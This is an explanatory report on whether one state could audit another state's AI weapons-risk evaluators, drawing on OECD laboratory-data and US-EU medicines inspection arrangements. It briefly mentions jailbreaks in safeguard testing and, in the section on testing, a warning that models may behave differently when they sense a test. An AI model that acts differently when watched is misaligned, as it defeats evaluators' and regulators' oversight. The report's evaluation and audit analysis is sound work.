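# On-site audit and inspection rights over foreign AI evaluators

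## What would one state check when it audits another state's AI evaluators?

An audit right over foreign AI evaluators lets one state examine how another state's testers reached a finding about an AI model. The findings here concern weapons uplift, the added ability an AI model gives someone trying to build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The evaluator is the body that runs the test, which may be a government institute, a private tester or a team inside the company that built the model. The home state is the state whose evaluator ran the test. The relying state accepts the finding without repeating the test, or has to decide whether to. In some older fields, including laboratory safety data and medicines, states accept each other's test or inspection results on stated conditions. Such an agreement is a recognition arrangement, and it may let the relying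 state send people to check. No published agreement appears to give any state that right for AI testing.

Suppose a company in State A has built a new model. State A's government institute tests it before release and reports that it would not meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. People in State B will be able to use the model the day it is released. State B has a small institute of its own, but no access to the unreleased model and no time to repeat the test, so its government must decide whether to rely on State A's report. The report could mislead State B if the testers used an earlier version of the model or had too little time, or if an official above them softened the wording.

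### What a weapons-risk test involves

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published a shared description of good testing practice. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers, and its advice on running a test applies equally to weapons questions.

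The evaluator starts with a particular version of the model. The same model can perform differently depending on the hosting company, because a host may compress it to save computing power or limit how much text it can take in at once. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the version, the host and all the settings. State B would want to know whether the model State A tested is the one now on sale.

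The evaluator also decides whether to test with safeguards on or off. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop users getting harmful information or actions out of a model, such as training it to refuse. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do. With safeguards on, a refusal shows only that they held against the testers' attempts, not what the model could tell someone who got past them. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to document and justify their choice, and to describe any jailbreaks (tricks for getting round the safeguards) they tried.

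State B would next check capability elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. Testers reword instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it several attempts at each question. A model on its default settings may fail at tasks it could do with better prompting, so weak elicitation can make it look safer than it is. Testers can also inflate the score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they later report. To prevent this, NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with two to five items for first exploration, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the reported result. The network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions matters more. Weak elicitation is the more worrying error when testers report no uplift, and State B could detect it only from records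 of what the testers tried and discarded.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, writing for the British government's institute, describe a common method in which testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open-ended questions give a much fuller picture. Open-ended answers are hard to grade because a valid answer can take many forms, so testers write a rubric with defined scoring levels and often have a second AI model apply it. NAAIMES advises testers to check the second model's scores against human judgements on a sample of answers.

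A score on such questions does not directly measure uplift. A human uplift study measures it more directly by comparing how well people do a task with the model and with, for instance, an internet search. The network left these studies out of its document, along with tests of safeguards. National guidance on uplift is also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* to public comment on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

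Last, someone has to turn scores into a conclusion. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for the network's series, gives a worked example of the statistical part. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The harder part is deciding how much help counts as "meaningful". State B would be relying on that judgement, but the network put the interpretation of results outside the scope of its document.

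Even careful testers can get a wrong answer, because models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. An audit could establish that State A's testers looked for this problem and reported it, but could not eliminate the problem.

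### The test, the evaluator and the overseer

State B can audit a single test, the evaluator, or the national overseer, which is the authority that inspects or accredits evaluators within State A.

In an audit of a single test, the auditors would check whether the finding follows from the work the testers did. They would compare the tested version of the model with the released one, read the logs of the model's answers and of the grading, and look for runs that the testers left out of the report. They would learn a good deal about that model but little about the next one tested.

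An audit of the evaluator checks whether it can produce sound findings in general, by examining its staff skills, record-keeping, security, working time and independence. Time is already a problem for private evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for a pre-release evaluation of its Astra model, NPR reported. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. AEF-1 also includes questions about conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one project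 had close personal relationships with company staff.

Independence is also a question for government institutes, including the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms its new name. The change is consistent with a directive from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American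 technologies by foreign governments", so a foreign auditor would be inspecting an office instructed to resist some kinds of foreign oversight.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from early November, CAISSI has no permanent leader, has a $10 million annual allocation (about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget) and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that an unnamed party had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The claim rests on these two anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that a finding changed. Still, a state that relies on CAISSI's reports would have reason to ask who can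 amend them before release, which it could not learn from the logs of a single test.

In some other fields, states usually audit each other's national overseers. Under the OECD's system for laboratory safety data, for instance, countries check each other's laboratory inspectors. This arrangement presupposes that one body does the testing and a separate public authority inspects it, but in AI the government institute often does the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute has built a large evaluation team since late 2023 and runs its own tests of models before release. Its US counterpart, CAISI, also leads evaluations itself, and its voluntary agreements with private evaluators do not give it the power to inspect them.

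In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. They found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample the power to act on their findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Inside the EU, NPR notes, the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Without such requirements, an overseer has less to supervise.

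*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The proposal is for private auditors who examine AI companies, so such a body would not automatically have authority over a government institute such as AISI or CAISI. If State A had such a body, State B could examine it and rely on it for many tests at once. Without one, State B has to ask to inspect State A's institute, which is part of another government and may hold classified material.

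### Kinds of audit

The terms below describe what prompts an audit, who carries it out and how the auditors get their information. The last column shows how each term applies to the two states.

| Kind | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine audit | Takes place on a schedule, with no particular suspicion | State B's auditors visit State A's institute every few years |
| For-cause inspection | Follows from a specific doubt | Someone in State B obtains alarming help from the released model, and State B asks to examine the test |
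| Observed inspection | The home state's own inspectors carry out an inspection while foreign auditors watch and judge it | State A's overseer inspects a private evaluator with State B's auditors in the room |
| Joint audit | A team from several other states audits one state's authority | State B and two other states send a team to State A's overseer |
| Remote audit | Auditors use live video, screen sharing or remote system access, with nobody on the premises | State A's staff open the test logs on a shared screen |
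| Document-only audit | Auditors rely on records and reports that the audited body supplies | State A sends its protocol, its settings and a selection of logs |

The kinds can overlap. For example, a for-cause inspection may be remote, and a routine audit may be document-only. State B can use an observed inspection only if State A has an overseer whose inspectors it can watch. Otherwise, a joint team would have to examine the institute directly.

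When to audit depends on what the auditors want to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and further reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The same reasoning applies to evaluators. State B could learn from a visit every few years whether State A's institute has competent staff and protects its findings from interference, but several models may come out between visits, and State B would need a quicker way to check the test of each one.

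How auditors get their information affects how much they can conclude. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge the top two infeasible for now. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. A document-only audit of State A's institute would have the weakness of the lower levels, since the institute would pick the documents.

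### What the international network has agreed

NAAIMES is the body best placed to organise checks between governments. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, they renamed it and refocused it on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The *Best Practice* document of July 2026 is the network's first. Members completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

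The NAAIMES document contains nothing on members auditing or inspecting one another. It is advice for third-party evaluators and covers only existing automated tests. NAAIMES does advise evaluators to keep full logs, label every run by purpose, and record each change to the protocol with the reason for it, so that "others" can judge whether the test was fair. These records would give an auditor much of what they need, but NAAIMES does not specify who the "others" are, and the document gives no one, including another state, a right to see the records.

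An auditor also needs a standard to judge the evaluator against, and work on such standards is recent too. The network based its document on a NIST draft about automated testing. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its announcement of the draft, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". AISI reports that the network plans to agree on further testing practices in its next round, particularly for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

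The Canadian post comes closer to the question of access. ISED separates what evaluators should tell the public from what they may share with trusted parties, including governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies. ISED proposes that evaluators keep weapons-related question sets from the public and explain instead how they built and validated them. In limited cases, they could share the questions with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need to know. They could also send records of successful jailbreaks securely to the model's developer or to institutions in the network. This would help State B if State A trusted it, and perhaps more if both belonged to the network. But the sharing would be voluntary, so State A would decide what to send, whereas an audit right would let State B ask for a run that State A left out.

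## How do OECD countries check each other's laboratory inspectors?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a system for accepting chemical safety tests across borders called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). A company can have a pesticide tested in Australia and submit the results in Germany, where regulators must accept the data if the test met the agreed standards. Australia's national overseer inspects the laboratory, and German officials do not normally visit it. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit Australia to check the overseer.

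### From laboratory fraud to shared rules

The rules behind Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) go back to a scandal in the United States. In the mid-1970s, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois had fabricated data in safety studies. The company was one of the country's largest contract laboratories, which test products for the companies that make them. Regulators had relied on its reports when deciding whether to allow drugs and pesticides, and officials who read only a finished report had little chance of noticing that the measurements were invented. A jury convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud in 1983.

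The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the OECD adopted its own GLP principles in 1981. GLP governs how a laboratory organises itself and how it plans, performs, records and reports a study. The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) describes what a final report should contain. The study director, the scientist in charge, signs a statement identifying any part of the work that did not follow GLP. The laboratory's quality assurance staff list the dates of their own checks and confirm that the report reflects the raw data. The report also explains any departures from the study plan and gives the location of the laboratory's records and samples, so that an inspector who arrives two years later can go back to the original measurements.

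A set of OECD Test Guidelines, separate from GLP, specifies which test a laboratory should run, and the regulator who receives the study still has to decide what the result means for public health. AI testing has no counterpart to the Test Guidelines, since the NAAIMES document is only advice. An inspector who applied GLP-style rules to State A's institute could confirm that the testers followed their plan and reported every run, but not that the plan was good enough to draw out the model's best performance.

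Three decisions of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, make up the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. The first, in 1981, requires member countries to accept data that a laboratory in another member country produced in line with the Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. It did not settle how a regulator could know that a foreign laboratory had followed GLP. The Council recommended some basic features of national monitoring in 1983 and replaced them in 1989 with a stronger act, which the OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) reproduces. The 1989 act requires each country to name an authority to inspect its laboratories and audit their studies. Other countries must then recognise that authority's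 assurance that a study followed GLP. In return, the country must explain its procedures to the others and let them ask about a particular laboratory "where good reason exists". A third act, in 1997, opened the system to countries outside the OECD.

These acts are legally binding on member countries, as an inspector at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, explained in *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019). Britain joined in its own right, so its partners still had to accept British data after it left the European Union.

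In practice, a regulator has to accept a foreign study only if the laboratory followed the Test Guidelines and GLP, a national programme inspected the laboratory, and that programme itself passed an OECD evaluation.

### Who takes part and what they save

In July 2026, the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* page listed all 38 members and seven non-members as participants in the arrangement. The non-members are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Of these, South Africa accepted first, in 2003, and Thailand most recently, in 2020, according to an OECD list of participants.

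A country that joins the OECD must still pass an evaluation before other countries have to accept its data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*, an undated status table, shows at least seven members without a successful evaluation: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg. These members must accept studies from countries that have passed, but those countries need not accept theirs. A government that wants its laboratories to win foreign customers therefore has a reason to let foreign inspectors in. A country may also pass for only some products. Argentina's status, for example, covers industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but not medicines.

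Some overseers inspect laboratories in countries that are outside the arrangement and have no approved programme, but under the OECD's 2019 guidance no other member has to accept the resulting studies. If an AI arrangement copied this rule, a state with private evaluators but no overseer could not gain recognition by inviting a foreign institute to inspect those evaluators.

Companies and governments have a strong financial reason to avoid repeating tests. A pesticide company spends about EUR 21.5 million testing one new active ingredient for health and environmental effects, according to the OECD's account of its chemicals work. The organisation's estimates of the total savings have risen over time, but they do not all measure the same thing:

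- A 2010 report, based on data from 2006 to 2008, put net savings from the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme at around EUR 177 million a year, as a later OECD review recalls.
- The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) raised the estimate to more than EUR 309 million a year, again for the OECD's chemicals work as a whole.
- The OECD's page of July 2026 gives around EUR 410 million a year and attributes it to MAD itself.

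The latest figure may therefore reflect a change in what the OECD counts as well as real growth. All three figures are the OECD's estimates of the value of its own work.

### How a country inspects its own laboratories

The 1995 guides describe two tasks for an inspector. In a facility inspection, the inspector examines the laboratory's management and procedures, interviews key technical staff and assesses the quality of its data. In a study audit, the inspector compares the raw data from a particular study with its report to check whether the report gives the data accurately, whether staff followed the study plan, and whether anything they did would undermine the result. In AI testing, the raw data would be the model's answers, the grading records and the settings for each run.

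Most overseers fully inspect each laboratory every two to three years, auditing at least one study each time. Some have no regular cycle and may inspect a laboratory only after a regulator receives a study from it. Inspectors must have no financial or other interest in the laboratory, the study or the company that paid for it. They may see commercially valuable information and occasionally take sensitive documents away, so each country has to bind them to confidentiality. They normally enter with the management's consent, but the OECD asks countries to define their inspectors' powers for cases where entry is essential to protect public health or the environment.

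In its answers to frequent questions, the OECD allows inspectors to examine a laboratory's internal quality assurance reports to see whether quality assurance works and whether managers act on problems. It forbids them to use the reports as an easy way to find faults, probably because staff would write less candidly if they expected inspectors to use their criticisms against the laboratory. The same problem would arise with an AI institute's internal review notes. A foreign auditor could learn a great deal from them, but testers who expected an auditor to read them might stop recording their doubts.

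If an inspector finds minor faults, the laboratory must correct them, and the inspector may return to check. If the faults are serious, the overseer can publish the details, recommend that regulators reject a study, remove the laboratory from the national programme or go to court. The laboratory must be able to contest the outcome.

By the end of March each year, each overseer sends its foreign counterparts a list of the laboratories it has inspected, with the date and type of each inspection, the kinds of test the laboratory performs and its compliance status. The OECD puts the lists from approved programmes on a password-protected website, where a regulator can look up a laboratory without contacting anyone in the home state. The 2019 guidance explains how regulators should read each status.

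| Status | What the overseer means | What a foreign regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | The laboratory follows GLP | It may accept the laboratory's studies |
| Pending | The overseer has not settled the matter and gives a reason | It should consult the overseer, since some overseers advise against accepting studies at this stage |
| Not in compliance | The laboratory does not follow GLP | It should reject GLP claims for studies completed since the last successful inspection |
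| Removed from programme | The overseer has taken the laboratory off its inspection programme | It should reject GLP claims for studies conducted after the last successful inspection |

A status of "in compliance" applies to the laboratory as a whole, even though inspectors may have audited only one or two of its studies. Between visits, a busy laboratory can complete many more studies that no inspector ever examines.

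Most overseers treat an inspection as relevant to a study even if it takes place up to three years after the study is completed, although some regulators insist on an earlier one. This works if a laboratory's staff and methods change slowly, but an AI model could be out of use before the inspector arrived.

### How foreign inspectors evaluate the overseer

Countries first exchange written information about their programmes, as the 1989 act requires. The most important items include the national GLP rules, the chemicals and tests covered, the overseer's legal status, its inspection procedures and timetable, the number and qualifications of its inspectors, and its powers over laboratories that break the rules. In its 1995 guides, the OECD accepted that a country might be unable to judge another's programme "solely on the basis of the exchange of written information", and recommended consultation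 and discussion between the authorities. On-site evaluations, introduced later, add direct observation.

Each evaluation covers one monitoring programme, and a country may have several. France and Japan, for instance, assign different products to different authorities. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, an update from mid-2023, lists seven visits in 2022, to programmes in Argentina, France, India, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United States. In the United States, the visitors evaluated the Environmental Protection Agency, so the country lets foreign inspectors judge a federal inspectorate, at least for chemical safety. The OECD had scheduled another seven visits for 2023, including one to Australia.

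Australia's overseer is the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA), which the government appointed to monitor good laboratory practice (GLP). Members of the OECD's Working Party on GLP, the committee in which the national overseers meet, evaluated NATA from 14 to 18 August 2023. In *OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)* (2023), NATA thanks the laboratories that hosted the team "for the witnessing of assessments". The team watched NATA's staff inspect Australian laboratories, mainly to evaluate the inspectors.

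Watching an inspection can give visitors good evidence of competence. If an inspector traces the figures in a report back to the original records, finds an unexplained gap and presses the study director about it, the visitors have seen that this inspector knows what to look for and is willing to challenge a laboratory. They can also see whether the overseer's staff follow its written procedures.

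The visiting team learns less about how the same inspector works when no foreign colleagues are present, and less still about inspectors it did not watch. A laboratory on a two-to-three-year cycle will undergo three to five full inspections in a decade, and a team that visits once in ten years can watch at most one. The team also learns almost nothing about whether any one study is true, unless the inspectors happened to audit that study during the visit. Even then, the visitors would be judging the quality of the audit, and they might not have time to check every record themselves.

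After the visit, the Working Party discusses the results and agrees on the conclusions and any recommendations in the final report, so the visiting team does not decide the outcome alone. The report is written for the other national overseers. Less than a month after the visit, NATA announced that its evaluation had been successful, and the OECD's status table lists Australia among the countries that have passed.

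The Working Party's decision creates the duty to accept data. When a member country passes for the first time, other members must accept its studies completed on or after the date the Working Party concludes that it complies. Acceptance of studies completed earlier, even after a successful visit, is voluntary. A non-member must also sign a letter to the OECD's Secretary-General before others have to accept its data. If a programme does not pass, regulators in other countries may refuse the studies it oversees. By the same logic, if a country failed a later evaluation, foreign regulators might stop accepting its laboratories' studies.

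The heads of the national overseers make up the Working Party, according to the MHRA inspector. They decide whether a programme passes, and the same group will evaluate their own programmes. They know the work well and have to rely on each other's inspections, which gives them a reason to be strict, but they may also hesitate to fail a colleague who will later judge them. The published accounts do not show which motive is stronger, and outsiders will find it hard to judge because the final report is written mainly for the overseers.

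Visiting evaluators also need training. In 2018 the members agreed that future evaluators would benefit from guidance, and in April 2022 a group led by New Zealand held a training session for new and less experienced evaluators. The group also wrote a checklist for observers and guidance on choosing the team. The members were still working out how to prepare their auditors more than three decades after the 1989 act.

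Visits can also fall behind the ten-year cycle. The OECD postponed every visit planned for 2020 and 2021 to 2022 or later because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Working Party discussed factors that reduced the risk of delay and agreed on a new timetable in April 2021.

### When a regulator doubts a particular study

MAD also lets a country request a for-cause inspection in another country, because the ten-year evaluation cannot help a regulator who has just received a suspicious report. For example, a German regulator might receive a study from an Australian laboratory in which the results vary unexpectedly and the explanation seems unrealistic. The regulator can ask for an audit of the study even if NATA lists the laboratory as "in compliance".

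The regulator first contacts the German overseer, which passes the request to NATA. The OECD's *Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits in Another Country* (2000) calls for a written request with reasons. The regulator explains its concerns in detail and decides with the overseer how deep the audit should go. NATA would normally lead, because the laboratory is in Australia. German inspectors can attend, and the regulator's own staff may join them if appropriate. Australia would pay for the inspection, and Germany would pay for its own staff.

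NATA would then send Germany a report in an agreed language, after protecting commercial secrets as Australian law requires. Unless German inspectors had attended and watched the comparison of the raw data with the study report, they would depend on NATA's account. That account might not include a clear verdict, since the law in some countries bars the overseer from drawing a formal conclusion about a single study. The German regulator would still have to decide whether to use the data.

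The OECD reserves this procedure for exceptional circumstances. A relying state cannot use it to pick a few foreign studies at random each year, although random checks could reveal problems that nobody yet suspects. The home state's overseer also stays in charge. If the overseer cannot fit the request into its programme, the requesting country may carry out the inspection itself, at its own expense, provided both sides agree.

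The OECD wrote these instructions because companies were increasingly splitting studies between countries. A laboratory in one country might treat the animals while one in another country examined the tissue samples, and the second laboratory might not belong to any inspection programme. Under the 2000 guidance, a country can request an inspection of any site that carried out part of a study, and of independent archives or quality assurance services where national law allows. An AI arrangement would need a similar rule if State A's institute hired a private evaluator in a third country to write its biology questions or grade the answers.

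If the home state refuses a request, the relying state may reject studies from the laboratory concerned. The Working Party's members also learn of the refusal and discuss it. NATA warns that regulators may also reject a laboratory's study if it turns inspectors away. The relying state does not need a power to force entry, because the company wants approval to sell its product and cannot get it without acceptable data. Relying states can also come under pressure, because the OECD encourages companies to notify its secretariat when a country rejects a study that qualifies under MAD.

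For AI models this penalty would often be weak. If State A's institute refused an audit, State B could declare that it no longer trusted the finding, but that alone would not keep the model off the market. The threat would matter much more if State B required an acceptable weapons-risk test before release.

When an audit finds a serious problem in a study, regulators in other countries may have the same study, because companies often submit one study to several regulators. The OECD's 1995 guides therefore recommend that overseers share such findings quickly rather than wait for the next annual list.

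### The allegations at LPT

In October 2019, two animal-protection groups, SOKO Tierschutz and Cruelty Free International, published footage from a site near Hamburg belonging to LPT, a German contract laboratory, where an undercover investigator had worked for several months. LPT was accused of mistreating animals and manipulating study data. In early 2020, local authorities withdrew the company's permission to keep animals for experiments.

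That response does not show that GLP inspectors missed falsified studies. Permission to keep laboratory animals falls under animal-protection law, and a laboratory can mistreat animals while recording its measurements correctly. To show that GLP monitoring failed, someone would have to identify a false study, show that inspectors examined it or should have, and explain why they missed the problem. The allegations and the withdrawn permission do not establish these things, so LPT is a weaker test of MAD than a proven fraud would be.

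The allegations point to a kind of deception that inspections are poorly suited to catch. A study audit compares the report with the raw data, so it can expose a laboratory that recorded one result and reported another. But if a technician replaced a dead animal with a live one and wrote nothing down, the report and the data would agree. An inspector might still notice a discrepancy in the animal purchase records or learn something revealing in an interview. The regulator's best clue might be a result that was oddly consistent or out of line with other research.

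The OECD's evaluation of Germany's programme is one step further from the laboratory than an inspection, because the visitors watch inspectors at work. If they watch a competent inspector examine false but consistent records, they may see nothing wrong with the inspection. The OECD's status table lists Germany as having passed, and that could be a fair judgement of its inspectors even if staff at one laboratory had deceived them.

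The same gap would exist in AI testing if a model gave dangerous help during a run and the tester deleted that run before it entered the logs. An overseer could make this harder by requiring software that records every run automatically and prevents staff from altering the record. GLP already requires electronic archives to keep staff from changing or deleting records without detection. Such software would not help if the tester ran the model outside the recording system. The allegations about LPT came from someone who had worked inside the laboratory, so State B would also have reason to ask whether staff at State A's institute could report misconduct safely, and whether their reports would reach a foreign government that relied on the finding.

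## How did US and EU medicines regulators come to rely on each other's inspections?

Medicines regulators review drugs and inspect the factories that make them. US and European inspectors used to visit some of the same factories in the same year, even when a factory had a strong record. The United States and the European Union tried to end this duplication with an agreement in 1998, but it stalled. They tried again in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised a human-medicines inspectorate in every EU country. In AI testing, the evaluator corresponds to the factory and the national overseer to the inspectorate.

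### The agreement that stalled

Both attempts concern good manufacturing practice (GMP), the controls a factory uses to make sure every batch of a drug has the right identity, strength and purity. The 1998 agreement covered six industries, and its *Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* dealt with drug factories. Regulators had three years to decide whether the two sides' inspection systems were "equivalent", which meant similar enough that each side could get the information it needed from the other's reports. The two sides had to agree unanimously on which authorities were equivalent. After the three years, each side would normally endorse the other's inspection reports, including the inspectors' judgement of whether the factory complied. The annex covered routine inspections and pre-approval inspections, which a regulator carries out before deciding whether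 to allow a drug on the market.

The FDA therefore had to assess 15 countries by the end of 2001. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) that eight months into the transition, the FDA had a plan but no method for applying the annex's roughly 30 criteria. FDA officials acknowledged that they had not yet identified which features of the US system another country would need to have. They intended to let the assessment teams decide as they went along and record their decisions for later cases.

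The FDA planned to review each country's laws and procedures, visit to confirm they were in place, and then judge how well the inspectors performed. It estimated this would take about $10 million and 125 staff-years over four years. The US and EU also disagreed about what good manufacturing practice (GMP) meant, so they kept both definitions in the annex and attributed one to each side.

The regulators acknowledge that they never fully implemented the annex, but their public accounts do not explain why. PharmTech, a trade magazine, names two main obstacles. The US and EU disagreed about how far to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA was reluctant to accept that every national authority in the EU was competent. The second problem became critical in 2004, when ten more countries joined the EU.

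### A new law and a chance to watch

In 2012, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which let the FDA make agreements to recognise foreign drug inspections if it found the foreign authority capable of meeting US requirements, as Brennan (2017) explains in *US and EU Forge Landmark Agreement to Mutually Recognize Drug Manufacturing Inspections*. The law also removed part of the confidentiality problem by addressing trade secrets, which matter because an inspection report often describes a company's equipment and processes.

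Under the 2012 law, the FDA can share certain trade secrets from inspections with a foreign government without the company's written consent. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the agency must first certify that the government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect the information, and then obtain its written commitment to do so. The FDA took years to put this into practice. In Brennan (2016), *FDA and EMA Progressing Toward Mutual Recognition of GMP Inspections*, an official of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said the FDA had only just clarified the conditions internally.

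Meanwhile, the EU had invited the FDA to observe its Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from some European countries audit the inspectorate of another. In 2014 the FDA watched auditors from the United Kingdom and Norway examine Sweden's inspectorate. It observed seven more audits in 2015, in Greece, Germany, Croatia, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Italy and Hungary. By March 2017 the total had reached 14. These observations began more than two years before the two sides signed a new annex.

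### How a joint audit works

The Joint Audit Programme started in 2002, according to HMA, the group of national medicines agency heads that created it. It covers 44 inspectorates in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some countries have more than one because they have separate authorities for human and veterinary medicines. EMA's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2020) sets a five-year cycle, which requires eight or nine audits a year. Only three took place in 2022, but eleven did in 2023, and the group planned 24 for the following two years.

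An inspectorate first assesses itself against a checklist of 78 indicators. A team of trained auditors from other countries then reviews its documents and visits the inspectorate. The checklist began as a guide developed by Canada's health ministry (EMA, *Joint Audit Programme*), and inspectorates in many countries now use the same version. PIC/S, the international inspectors' body that maintains the checklist, explains how auditors should judge each indicator (PIC/S, 2020). For example, they check whether the law lets inspectors enter a manufacturing site at any reasonable time and obtain documents as evidence, and whether the inspectorate has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Of the 78 indicators, 48 are in areas that PIC/S classes as critical.

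Auditors can answer many of these questions from documents, but they also watch the inspectorate's staff at work. EMA's *Joint Audit Programme for EEA GMP inspectorates* (2019) describes the procedure for these observed inspections:

- The auditors choose a factory from the inspectorate's existing schedule and agree the choice with the inspectorate.
- No more than two auditors attend, and the inspectorate's own staff lead the inspection.
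- The auditors may not question the company unless the lead inspector agrees, and then only to learn about the inspection process.
- They judge whether the inspectors have the right skills, follow their written method, cover the critical activities and base their observations on facts.
- The inspectorate writes its usual report on the factory, and the auditors write a separate report on the inspectorate.

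Inspectors may work more carefully while auditors watch, as in the OECD's evaluations. In these audits, the inspectorate may also limit the visit to part of the factory. The auditors' review of the inspectorate's training, staffing and past work partly compensates for this.

After the visit, the lead auditor writes a report with a conclusion on each indicator. If the inspectorate falls short, it proposes corrective actions and a timetable. A committee of national officials adopts the report, tracks the corrections and can refer serious unresolved problems to the agency heads.

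Under the 2020 rules, foreign observers may not question the inspectorate during the audit or ask for copies of the documents under review, and they receive the final report only if the inspectorate agrees. Since July 2020, however, a country with a recognition agreement can also send a co-auditor, as GMP Publishing's *EMA* notice reported. A co-auditor takes part in the audit team's decisions but cannot lead the team. The final report must describe any disagreement between the co-auditor and the lead auditor.

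The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is a non-binding arrangement among 56 authorities, including the FDA and those of the EU countries. It runs a similar programme, periodically reassessing each member. Under an agreement that took effect in August 2016, PIC/S and the European agencies accept each other's audits, so an inspectorate does not have to undergo two similar reviews. This saves money, but if one team overlooks a problem, every authority that relies on its report may overlook it too.

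AI institutes have no such programme for a foreign government to observe. To copy this approach, the members of NAAIMES would first have to agree on a checklist and start auditing each other.

### How the two sides assessed each other

The United States signed the new annex in January 2017 and the EU in March. The annex, published in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), lets each side decide for itself which of the other's authorities to recognise, whereas in 1998 each had to persuade a joint committee first. The EU decides whether the FDA is "equivalent", and the FDA decides whether each European authority is "capable". Neither standard requires identical procedures.

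The FDA assessed each country separately because national authorities have some discretion in how they carry out EU law. Before an assessment could begin, the authority had to send the FDA a package containing:

- the final report of a joint audit that the FDA had been free to observe, with the observed inspection report and any corrective measures
- a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, signed by a senior official
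- four factory inspection reports, including those from the observed inspections
- its procedures for completing reports and for training inspectors, with the training files of the inspectors behind the four reports
- its latest inventory of the factories it oversees

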